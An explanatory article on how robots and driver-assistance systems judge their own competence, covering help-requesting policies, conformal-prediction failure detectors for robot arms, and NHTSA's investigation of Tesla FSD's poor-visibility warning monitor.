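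The simulated car needed fewer than 60 responses to choose the right level of autonomy in almost 90 per cent of situations while passing an obstacle. Basich and colleagues limited how far it could generalise, so it could not apply approval to edge out when an oncoming car was far away to a car at another distance. By the end, it passed obstacles without supervision.

The people in these experiments were simulated by programs that answered consistently, apart from a small error rate. In the 2022 route simulation, the car needed about twice as many responses to settle on the right levels of autonomy when the simulated person was correct 80 per cent of the time as when they were correct 90 per cent of the time. The car also learned to adapt without a handover, by avoiding downtown Amherst and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have required more human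 help.

### When an override is not about the robot

Correct feedback can look random to a robot that lacks the information needed to explain it. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them. If its model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of door, a person's approval of only push doors will seem arbitrary, and the robot will end up asking for help at both.

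Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, proposed using the feedback to find the missing information, and the journal version develops the method. The robot first looks for situations where it can't confidently predict the person's response. It then searches the features it can sense but doesn't yet use in planning, such as the weather or a vehicle waiting behind it. It retrains its predictor with each candidate feature and adds the best one if it also improves predictions on separate data.

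In the obstacle simulation, this let the car choose the right level in all or nearly all the situations it visited, after fewer than 50 responses. A version without the method permanently left many situations to the human driver, including some the car could have handled.

Real drivers are harder to model. The 2022 paper reports preliminary override data from two safety drivers in a prototype car, and the features associated with their interventions differed. One feature had a correlation of −0.17 with one type of override for the first driver and −0.55 for the second. The paper's text states that no correlation was stronger than 0.4, which its own table contradicts. Still, its conclusion that one model won't fit both drivers seems reasonable, and a car that has learned from one safety driver may have to learn again with another.

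One of the simulated drivers takes over because other vehicles are waiting behind, even though the car is driving safely. This override comes from embarrassment and isn't evidence about the car's vision. The Oxford record avoids this problem because it relies on comparing detections with lidar rather than on the driver's opinion. But it doesn't include whether an error mattered to the drive, which a good supervisor would consider.

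A missed override is more dangerous than a needless one, because at the supervised level the robot treats the absence of an override as a sign that the person accepts its action. Suppose the vision model misses one pedestrian in twenty and the supervisor notices only half of those misses. The overrides then suggest an error rate of one in forty. If the supervisor looks away altogether, the robot records no errors and asks that same supervisor for permission to drive unsupervised. Basich and colleagues assume a supervisor who understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting what it can't do. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drone study, people accepted false sightings, which suggests that this is a strong assumption.

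### In a place without a history

The Oxford car has no observations at a new place, so it treats every success rate as equally likely, and the probability of failing equals τ. If the costs are equal, the car denies autonomy there when τ is 0.6 but offers it when τ is 0.4. Engineers who want the car to be cautious in new places have to set the costs and τ together, or start with a distribution that favours lower success rates.

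A familiar place can also change. Suppose a crossing has 90 successes in 100 observations, and then the council installs a bike rack that causes the detector to make errors. At a τ of 0.6 and equal costs, the location method would need about 50 further failures before it denied autonomy there. Giving recent observations more weight would shorten the delay but make the estimate less certain.

The competence-aware robot can apply some of what it has learned to new places. If it has learned to cross quiet roads with good visibility, it can do the same on similar roads elsewhere, provided its model includes the features that matter. Otherwise it falls back on its starting permissions. But if blue doors are safe in one building and locked in the next, a confident generalisation from the first building to the second will be wrong.

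*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) combines the two approaches. The robot learns to predict errors in its own perception, uses those predictions to estimate how well it will navigate each part of a new map, and corrects the estimates as it travels. In the reported experiments, this reduced navigation failures by more than 80 per cent compared with competence-aware planners that lacked the perception estimate. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) applies a similar idea within a single image, estimating the vision model's competence in each region and rejecting paths near the weak ones. If no safe path remains, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away, without involving a person.

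### Learning whether help will help

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors with real people who had something else to do. Neither the Oxford car nor the early competence-aware robot had faced that situation. The Spot robot's software estimates how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. It learned from 134 simulated missions, and it tends to ask when progress alone looks poor and help looks useful.

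Twenty participants each supervised three ten-minute missions while also checking the labels on objects the robot had detected. In one mission the robot never asked for help. In another it followed fixed rules for when to ask, for example when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third it used the learned policy.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
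| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | none | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The learned policy led to more exploration with fewer interruptions, and participants reported a lower workload. The differences in recovery time and trust were not statistically significant. With 20 people, most of them novices, the study could have missed modest effects on either.

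This experiment is better evidence about asking people for help than any of the simulations, because the participants could be slow, distracted or wrong. It is weaker evidence about vision, because the policy's inputs are the robot's movement, its exploration progress and a local map of obstacles. The policy can learn from these to detect when the robot is stuck, but it would be unlikely to request help if the robot kept moving quickly while mislabelling everything it passed. The participants had to catch labelling errors themselves by checking the labels one at a time.

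## Robot arms that stop and ask for help with a set error rate

In most of the designs so far, engineers chose the threshold for asking by judgement or by weighing the consequences of errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that calculates a threshold from examples with known answers. If new cases resemble those examples, it limits how often one kind of error occurs. Researchers have used it on robot arms to decide when an arm should ask which action a person wants and to detect when an arm is failing at its task.

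### A cut-off from 99 examples

Suppose an arm's planning model gives a confidence score to each of several possible actions. Engineers collect 99 situations that the model did not train on and label the correct action in each. The error score for each situation is 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the correct action, so a confidence of 0.80 gives an error score of 0.20.

If the engineers accept losing the correct action in 10 per cent of cases, they sort the 99 error scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose error score is at or below the cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 0.70, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.30.

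The correct action in the new situation also has an error score, though nobody knows yet which action that is. If the new situation comes from the same source as the other 99, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the robot keeps the correct action at least 90 per cent of the time.

For n examples and a permitted error rate ε, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where

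k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

The extra 1 counts the new case. An error rate of 10 per cent needs at least nine examples, and 1 per cent needs at least 99. With fewer examples, k is larger than n, and the robot has to keep every action.

The argument holds even when the confidence scores are inaccurate. A poor model often gives the correct action a low score, which loosens the cut-off and leaves more actions on the list.

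### One option left, or several

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In its system, KnowNo, a large language model receives a text description of the scene and proposes four next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. If exactly one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

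In one of the paper's examples, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Suppose the model scores the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.37. With a minimum score of 0.30, both options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", that option might score 0.88 and be the only one left, so the robot would act. If all five options scored 0.20, none would remain, and the robot would also ask.

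The researchers tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent correct plans. It reached 87 per cent by asking for help in 67 per cent of tasks. Without help, 62 per cent of plans were correct. A simpler rule, which kept adding options until their total confidence reached a set level, needed help in 81 per cent of tasks to reach the same 87 per cent.

In a test without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 replaced the original language model. This weaker model still met the target by asking for help more often. It got 87 per cent of plans correct, but the help rate rose to 86 per cent.

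In another test, an arm sorted toy food over several steps. Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences, using the model's lowest confidence in a correct action at any step. They aimed for 75 per cent of plans to be correct, and 76 per cent were correct over 50 trials. But the robot asked for help at 58 per cent of steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby for almost all of them.

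In the kitchen, 87 per cent of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 76 per cent of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and it assumes that the text describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. If a vision model labels the metal bowl as plastic, the language model chooses from a false description, and the cut-off does not protect against that error.

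### An average over similar cases

The permitted error rate is an average, so the rate in rare conditions can be much higher. An arm that rules out the correct action in 5 per cent of cases on tidy tables and 55 per cent on cluttered ones still meets a 10 per cent limit if 90 per cent of its work is on tidy tables.

The robot's error rate can also be higher when it acts alone than it is overall. KnowNo's kitchen target allowed 15 errors in 100 tasks, and the robot acted without help in 33 of them. If all 15 errors fell among those 33, the robot would be wrong in nearly half of its unassisted choices and still meet the target. Errors are less dangerous when the robot asks for help, because a person who sees no acceptable option can stop it.

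How often the robot keeps the correct action also depends on which examples engineers happen to collect. With 99 examples and a 10 per cent error limit, it keeps the correct action in 90 per cent of cases on average across all the sets they might have collected, but about one set in 100 would give a true rate below 82 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter cut-off so that at least 99 per cent of sets would meet the target. Labelling the examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

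### SAFE: reading failure from inside the model

A vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements, without the text description that KnowNo needs. It plans a short sequence of movements, carries out some of them, then takes in new images. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report that such models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. They built a failure detector, also called SAFE, so that a robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help.

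SAFE takes as input the values from the model's last internal layer, just before the model converts them into movements. A small network turns these values into a failure score at each time step. SAFE trains this network on complete runs of many tasks, with each run labelled only as a success or a failure. The network adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

Engineers set the alarm threshold from successful runs. Scores usually change over the course of a task, so the threshold does too. In a simplified version, engineers average the score curves of 99 successful runs and find the furthest that each run rises above the average. To limit false alarms to 10 per cent of successful runs, they add the 90th smallest of these rises to the average curve. If a new successful run resembles the 99, it has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever crossing the threshold.

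This limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the limit. In KnowNo, the limit applies to losing the correct plan, so "10 per cent error" means something different in the two systems. To limit missed failures, engineers would also have to calibrate on failed runs.

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a door, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth. They collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. They randomly held back three tasks to serve as new ones, and repeated this for five different splits.

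The table gives results for the better of SAFE's two versions on the real arm. Each result is the percentage chance that a failed run has a higher peak score than a successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing. OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST are vision-language-action models, and LIBERO and SimplerEnv are sets of simulated tasks.

| Test | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Best other method, new tasks |
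|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 | 80.4 | 85.3 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 74.7 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8 | 64.2 | 60.3 |

On the real arm, SAFE scored the failed run higher than the successful one in about seven of every eight pairs for familiar tasks, but in fewer than two of every three (64.2%) for new ones. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were so diverse that their failures had little in common. The result for new tasks is probably more relevant, since a general-purpose arm will often face them.

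Other methods did better on new tasks in two of the simulated tests. Both methods compare ten candidate plans at every step, which made π0-FAST take more than twice as long to respond.

### How early the alarm comes

To measure the warning time, Gu and colleagues asked people to watch recordings of failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 15 per cent, SAFE often raised its alarm before the marked moment. For π0-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40 per cent of the failures after the first time step.

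The comparison somewhat favors SAFE because when an arm froze or kept missing its grasp, the annotators marked the failure only after a few seconds or a few attempts. In the two real-arm failures that the paper illustrates, the alarm came only after the arm had frozen in one and after an object had slipped from the gripper in the other. The paper does not give the warning times in seconds, so readers can't tell whether a supervisor would have had time to respond.

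An alarm at the first step may reflect a difficult task or an awkward starting position, since the robot can't yet be making a mistake. The warning is useful if the robot can ask for help before it moves. But a supervisor who checks the camera would see nothing wrong and might dismiss the alarm.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, attribute badly timed alarms to SAFE's training labels. If an arm drops a pot halfway through a run, SAFE's training treats the whole run as failing, including the part before the drop. Ma and colleagues instead marked the moment when each run first went clearly wrong. To reduce the labelling, they trained their detector on automatically detected signs of trouble in the planned movements, such as freezing or sudden changes of direction. People then labelled only the runs about which the detector was most uncertain. Ma and colleagues report better detection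 and timing with three models, all in simulation.

Another approach is to predict the result of a movement before the arm makes it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to recognise failure in camera images and another to predict how the first network's internal summary of the scene will change after the planned movements. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present scene or the predicted one looks too risky.

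With OpenVLA in simulation, ReAP's first alarm came 33 per cent of the way through a failed run on average, compared with 64 per cent for SAFE. These averages count a missed failure as 100 per cent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that triggered no alarm, was 77 per cent for ReAP and 69 per cent for SAFE. With π0, ReAP's alarms came slightly later than SAFE's, at 40 per cent against 38, and both had a balanced accuracy of about 87 per cent. Liu and colleagues also tested ReAP on a real robot with three tasks and report that it worked with little delay.

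Raising an alarm on either score causes more false alarms than using one score alone, as with DroneResponse's two measurements. ReAP sets a separate threshold for each score, so a 10 per cent false-alarm limit on each allows up to 20 per cent in total. Engineers who want 10 per cent overall could allow 5 per cent for each score or calibrate the combined alarm directly.

SAFE and ReAP both need failed runs for training, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) avoids the need for failed runs by combining two signals. One measures how far the model's internal values are from those it produced on its training data. The other compares successive movement plans where they overlap in time. If one plan has the arm on the left of the table in half a second and the next has it on the right at that same moment, the plans are inconsistent.

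VLA-FAIL was tested on six real tasks with two models, using about 80 runs for each pairing of task and model. It increased the time per decision from 77 to 78 milliseconds with one model and from 136 to 139 with the other. Its accuracy varied widely, from 0.63 to 1.00 on a precision-recall measure where 1 is perfect.

Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss cases where a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because both signals can look normal. They also say that it gives no formal safety guarantee and that nobody should rely on it alone around people.

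### What a change of scene does to the limit

The argument for the cut-off holds only if the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Covariate shift breaks this condition. If clutter raises the scores of successful runs, a new successful run in a cluttered room is more likely to rank near the top, and more than 10 per cent of these runs will set off the alarm.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In the calibration runs, peak scores average 0.40 for successes and 0.65 for failures, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. Limiting false alarms to 10 per cent gives a threshold of 0.53 in every row.

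| Conditions | False alarms in successful runs | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 10% | 89% |
| Clutter raises all scores by 0.10 | 39% | 99% |
| Dim light lowers all scores by 0.10 | 1% | 59% |

In dim light, false alarms stay within the set limit, but the detector misses 41 per cent of failures instead of 11. A supervisor would notice only that the robot was asking for help less often.

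Gu and colleagues found that the limit did not reliably hold when they calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and applied it to new ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the limit in two of the five tests but was higher in the other three, including the one on the real arm.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such changes. They ran the robot again with distracting objects, different backgrounds and reworded instructions, and added these runs to the data for training and calibration. Then they tested both versions of the detector on a real Franka arm in harder conditions, including new objects, clutter and altered lighting.

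The added runs raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST and from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0. But an alarm on every run would have scored 0.77 with π0-FAST and 0.73 with π0, so the improved detector for π0 still did worse than constant alarms. F1 does not count successful runs correctly left alone, which favours constant alarms when most runs fail. The scores are also averages over permitted error rates from 10 to 90 per cent, and few supervisors would choose the higher ones.

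Real calibration data were scarce. For π0, the team had 14 successful runs in ordinary conditions and nine in altered ones. With 14 runs, the error limit can't be set below one in 15, or 6.7 per cent. To save effort, the team trained the detector in simulation and used real runs only to set the threshold, which worked better than using the small set of real runs for both.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. The added runs bring the calibration data closer to the conditions the team expects, but a robot may still meet a change that the data does not cover.

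### Reweighting and online recalibration

Reweighting the calibration examples can restore the average guarantee when only the mix of conditions has changed. Engineers weight each example by the frequency of its conditions in operation divided by their frequency in calibration. They then choose the cut-off by total weight instead of by the number of examples.

Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration examples come from tidy tables and 9 from cluttered ones, but half of the robot's work is now on cluttered tables. Each tidy example gets a weight of 0.55, and each cluttered one gets 5.5. A new cluttered table also gets a weight of 5.5, which brings the total weight to 104.5.

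For a 10 per cent limit, at most 10.45 of this weight can lie above the cut-off. The method must count the new case as above it, which leaves 4.95. That is less than the weight of one cluttered example, so the cut-off must be at least as high as the highest of the nine cluttered scores. The guarantee holds again, but it depends heavily on one example, and the robot will probably ask for help more often.

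Engineers can estimate the weights for the calibration examples from images of the new setting, without labelling the correct actions. If the estimated weights are wrong, the error-rate guarantee no longer holds. Reweighting also can't help with conditions that are missing from the calibration data, because there are no examples of them to give more weight to.

Online recalibration adjusts the threshold during operation. For a detector like SAFE, the update after each successful run could be

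new working rate = old working rate + step × (target − error)

The working rate is the false-alarm rate that the software currently allows when it sets its threshold. The error is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10 per cent and a step of 0.05, a false alarm lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points, and a successful run without an alarm raises it by 0.5 points. These changes cancel out when one in ten successful runs causes a false alarm.

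Over 1,000 successful runs, this keeps the average false-alarm rate within about 2 percentage points of the target, even if conditions change unexpectedly. It doesn't guarantee the rate for any particular run or day. The robot could raise far too many false alarms one morning in a new kitchen, then bring the average back near the target by raising fewer over the following weeks.

The method also requires someone to determine whether each alarm was false. If the arm stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, so the supervisor would have to judge from the video or let some flagged runs continue. Letting them continue is reasonable when the arm is folding a cloth, but much less so when it is carrying a knife.

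### After the robot asks

None of these experiments measured a supervisor's workload or response time. Gu and colleagues let every run finish without intervention, and Seligmann and colleagues left human takeover to future work. The student poster *Uncertainty-Aware Shared Autonomy*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes a robot that asks for help when its uncertainty crosses a conformal threshold. In preliminary tests with a 5 per cent error tolerance, the system identified only 43.5 per cent of uncertain predictions. The Spot experiment, in which participants supervised a walking robot while doing other work, remains better evidence about interruptions.

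Ren and colleagues measured success after the robot asked for help, but they assumed that the person always answered correctly. In the food-sorting test, they simulated someone with fixed preferences for healthy food. A real supervisor might misunderstand the question or choose too quickly. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67 per cent of tasks, so if the person answered one request in ten wrongly, correct plans could fall from 87 to about 80 per cent, which is below the 85 per cent target even with a correctly set cut-off.

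## Tesla's camera-degradation warning under federal investigation

Unlike a robot arm, which can hold still, a car on a highway keeps moving while it waits for a person to respond. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's optional driver-assistance feature that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Glare, fog or dust can blind the cameras, so Tesla added a runtime monitor meant to detect this and alert the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls this monitor the degradation detection system. NHTSA has been investigating FSD's performance in poor visibility since October 2024.

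### An alert that asks nothing

Tesla's warning follows the same basic idea as the rescue drones, but the investigation covers more than three million cars, while DroneResponse's 2022 demonstration used four drones.

When a DroneResponse drone has low confidence in what it sees, it requests permission for one action and can keep searching while the supervisor looks at the pictures. Tesla's alert goes to a driver who is already responsible for the car and has to work out whether to brake, steer or do nothing. In Basich and colleagues' terms, the car drives at the supervised level. If FSD disengages, the car skips the verified level and drops to no autonomy.

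Tesla has not made public how far the car lowers its own autonomy in bad visibility. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks which conditions the system recognises and drives through, which make it disengage, and which it cannot recognise at all. If FSD stays engaged after an alert, the alert informs the driver without lowering the car's autonomy.

Unlike the drones, each car has its own supervisor, so when a low sun dazzles the cameras of a hundred Teslas, the alerts do not all go to one person. Tesla's Cybercab lacks this advantage; it began commercial service in Austin in September 2026 without a steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

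### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The car that hit the pedestrian was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

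On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the last investigative step before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. The table compares the 2024 figures with those in the document that opened the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

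| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injury incidents | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Latest model year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Suspected problem | The system does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The monitor does not detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The 2026 column has two injury incidents but only one injured person, and NHTSA doesn't explain why. It may have counted the fatal crash as an injury incident too, though it doesn't seem to have done so in 2024. Either way, the filings support a count of one death and one injury.

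The vehicle count covers Teslas equipped with FSD and is not a count of faulty cars. It rose by nearly 800,000 with the addition of two model years. NHTSA has separately asked Tesla how many of the cars have an active subscription.

The nine crashes are also hard for outsiders to examine. NHTSA gives public report numbers for only seven of them. It is looking at six more recent incidents that may be related but has not added them to the nine.

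The last row of the table shows that the investigation narrowed. In 2024 the suspected problem was FSD's whole response to poor visibility, and by 2026 it was only the monitor. A car that failed to see a stopped vehicle in fog but had warned its driver in time would fit the 2024 description but not the 2026 one.

### Not detected, too late, or never seen

NHTSA describes three failures, and one crash can involve all of them. In the first, the monitor does not detect that the cameras are degraded, so the driver gets no alert. This may be because the monitor relies only on those same cameras. A picture washed out by low sun should be fairly easy to recognise. Thin dust is probably harder, because the road just ahead can look normal while a car 100 metres away is no longer visible.

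In the second case, the alert comes too late. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". The agency has not published how many seconds before impact the alerts came, but a simple calculation shows how short the warning could be.

Suppose dust hides a stopped car until it is 80 metres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, hard braking on a dry road takes about 55 metres, which leaves the driver 25 metres, or 0.9 seconds, before having to brake. Many drivers need far longer than that to take over. If the monitor had detected the dust 300 metres before the stopped car, the driver would have had nearly nine seconds. A useful alert therefore has to warn of poor visibility before the obstacle appears.

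The car could also give the driver more time by slowing down on its own. At 50 kilometres an hour, braking to a stop takes about 14 metres, so a driver who first sees the stopped car at 80 metres has 4.8 seconds to react. NHTSA has asked whether FSD brakes or slows before it disengages.

The third failure was in the vision model itself, which lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA reports this for each of the additional crashes it found in Tesla's replies. Electrek applies the finding more broadly, but NHTSA's wording does not clearly cover all nine crashes.

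A monitor could detect trouble when a vehicle disappears from the model's view without leaving the lane, but not when the model never detected the vehicle at all. NHTSA has not published how many crashes involved each failure, so any remedy is hard to judge. A more sensitive monitor could help with the first two failures but would not extend the cameras' range.

### An update that might have mattered in three crashes

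The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

Tesla claimed only that the update may have affected three of the crashes, not that it would have prevented them. An alert half a second earlier, for example, would affect a crash but might not prevent it. The method behind the estimate is not public. Tesla did not claim a possible effect on the other six crashes, and NHTSA has concerns about both the original monitor and the updated version. When the agency opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

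Separately, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera degradation that glare causes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the preliminary evaluation. The name suggests software that works from the sensor's raw light readings, which may keep detail that an ordinary processed picture loses in bright sun. It would presumably help less in fog or dust, which scatter or block the light before it reaches the lens.

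NHTSA asks Tesla to assess whether photon-counting would have improved detection in each crash. It also asks whether photon-counting led Tesla to change the monitor's thresholds. If engineers relaxed the thresholds because they overestimated how well the cameras would handle glare, the monitor would miss more failures.

### What NHTSA asked in July

The July letter contains 24 requests, several of them about timing. For each condition that makes FSD disengage, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise it after it comes into view, then how long it takes to alert the driver, to decide whether to stay engaged, and to disengage. These steps use up part of the time available for handing control to the driver, and nobody outside Tesla and the agency appears to have the figures.

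For each crash, the agency wants the software version, the speed at impact and the time between the last visibility alert and the crash. It also asks whether the car had photon-counting or a newer monitor called Vision Failsafe Ranker. Without the software versions, investigators can't tell whether a crash shows a fault that Tesla has since corrected or one that remains after the correction.

Tesla must also count the alerts before each crash in three groups: visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". An alert in the last group would mean that the software detected poor visibility without warning the driver. Whether that happened in any of the nine crashes is not public.

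NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any tests of whether drivers still recognised that they had to act. A driver who is looking at the road, or at a phone, can easily miss a silent message on a screen. But drivers would soon learn to ignore a loud alert that sounded at every patch of glare, so Tesla may have had a sensible reason for the change. Tesla's reason isn't public. The change cannot have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened in 2023.

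The agency also suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the cars have. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sun.

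A driver who believes those statements has a reason to stay relaxed in weather that calls for attention. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla for its evidence on how well customers understand the limits, where drivers may put their hands, what else they may do while FSD is on, and how those activities affect their reaction times.

A crash in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 is an extreme example of inattention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part. If his account is right, a yellow message without a chime would not have woken him.

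### Why nine crashes give no failure rate

The nine crashes are in the file because something went wrong, so they don't show how often the monitor works. Drivers don't file a report when an alert comes on in fog and they slow down safely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one missed or late warning in 100 leads to a crash. Nine crashes would then imply 900 missed or late warnings. The monitor would have failed one time in ten if Teslas on FSD had met seriously degraded visibility 9,000 times, but only one time in a thousand if they had met it 900,000 times. The known crashes are equally consistent with both rates.

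The true number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) counted a crash if FSD was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The July 2026 letter shortens that window to 15 seconds, so a crash that happens 20 seconds after FSD hands over to the driver in fog no longer qualifies.

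The July letter asks how often the older monitor and Vision Failsafe Ranker each gave true alarms, gave false alarms, missed failures, and correctly stayed silent. It also asks how many of the training and test examples showed fog, glare or dust. The alarm figures would help show how well each system detects failures, but they could overstate performance on the road because Tesla's test set may contain a much easier mix of conditions.

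In a separate request, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any trade-offs in changes made since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including changes in the number of missed detections. Needless braking on a highway is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. A company that receives many complaints about it has good reason to make its system less sensitive, but any resulting missed detections are much harder to notice than the reduction in needless braking.

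### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and developed the degradation detection system as part of the move to cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's reasons for the move. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar was lowering the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more confusion than information. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network are the right way to build a general self-driving system.

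The first part describes a real engineering problem. Radar can pick up reflections and misread objects, and when its readings conflict with the cameras', the software has to choose which to use. If it often relies on false radar readings, the car brakes unnecessarily. A good camera system might work better without a poor radar.

The comparison with human eyes is less persuasive in fog. People crash in fog too, and those who drive safely notice that they can't see and slow down. A camera-only car needs the same ability, and the investigation is examining whether Tesla's cars have it.

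Jalopnik argues that Tesla could use radar to detect obstacles beyond visual range, because the conditions that blind FSD's cameras have little effect on radar. Radar might also help the monitor recognize camera degradation. If radar picks up a vehicle ahead that the cameras miss, the cameras may have degraded. The Oxford team used lidar in a similar way. But with this approach, every false radar reading could cause a false alarm.

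Second-hand reports suggest some doubt inside Tesla about removing radar. Electrek writes that the company's own engineers advised against it. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, reports that Musk conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. If that is accurate, part of the disagreement was about the quality of the radar on sale at the time.

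During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" to NHTSA. The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone, and has asked for the related tests, reports and internal messages. The document's contents are not public. The Romanian site Playtech, in *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, warns that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. The title does not prove that Tesla considered removing radar a mistake.

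The nine crashes can't resolve the dispute either, because there is no comparison with similar cars that used radar. For such a comparison, the July letter requests any tests of performance in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change.

### Tesla's replies and the state of the case

Most of what Tesla has told NHTSA is confidential. In *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a Tesla lawyer asked the agency to keep the marked parts of the company's first reply confidential "in perpetuity". She wrote that they described how FSD behaves in reduced visibility, how the company investigated one incident and how effective it believed the system was. She argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own cars and that hostile people could use it to damage the brand.

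The following summer, Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire reply, so no public version exists (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025)). In March 2026, it also requested confidentiality for data on eight reported incidents (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026)). As a result, the public knows Tesla's position in this case mainly through short summaries by the agency investigating it. Companies often keep technical details confidential, and doing so is not evidence of a defect.

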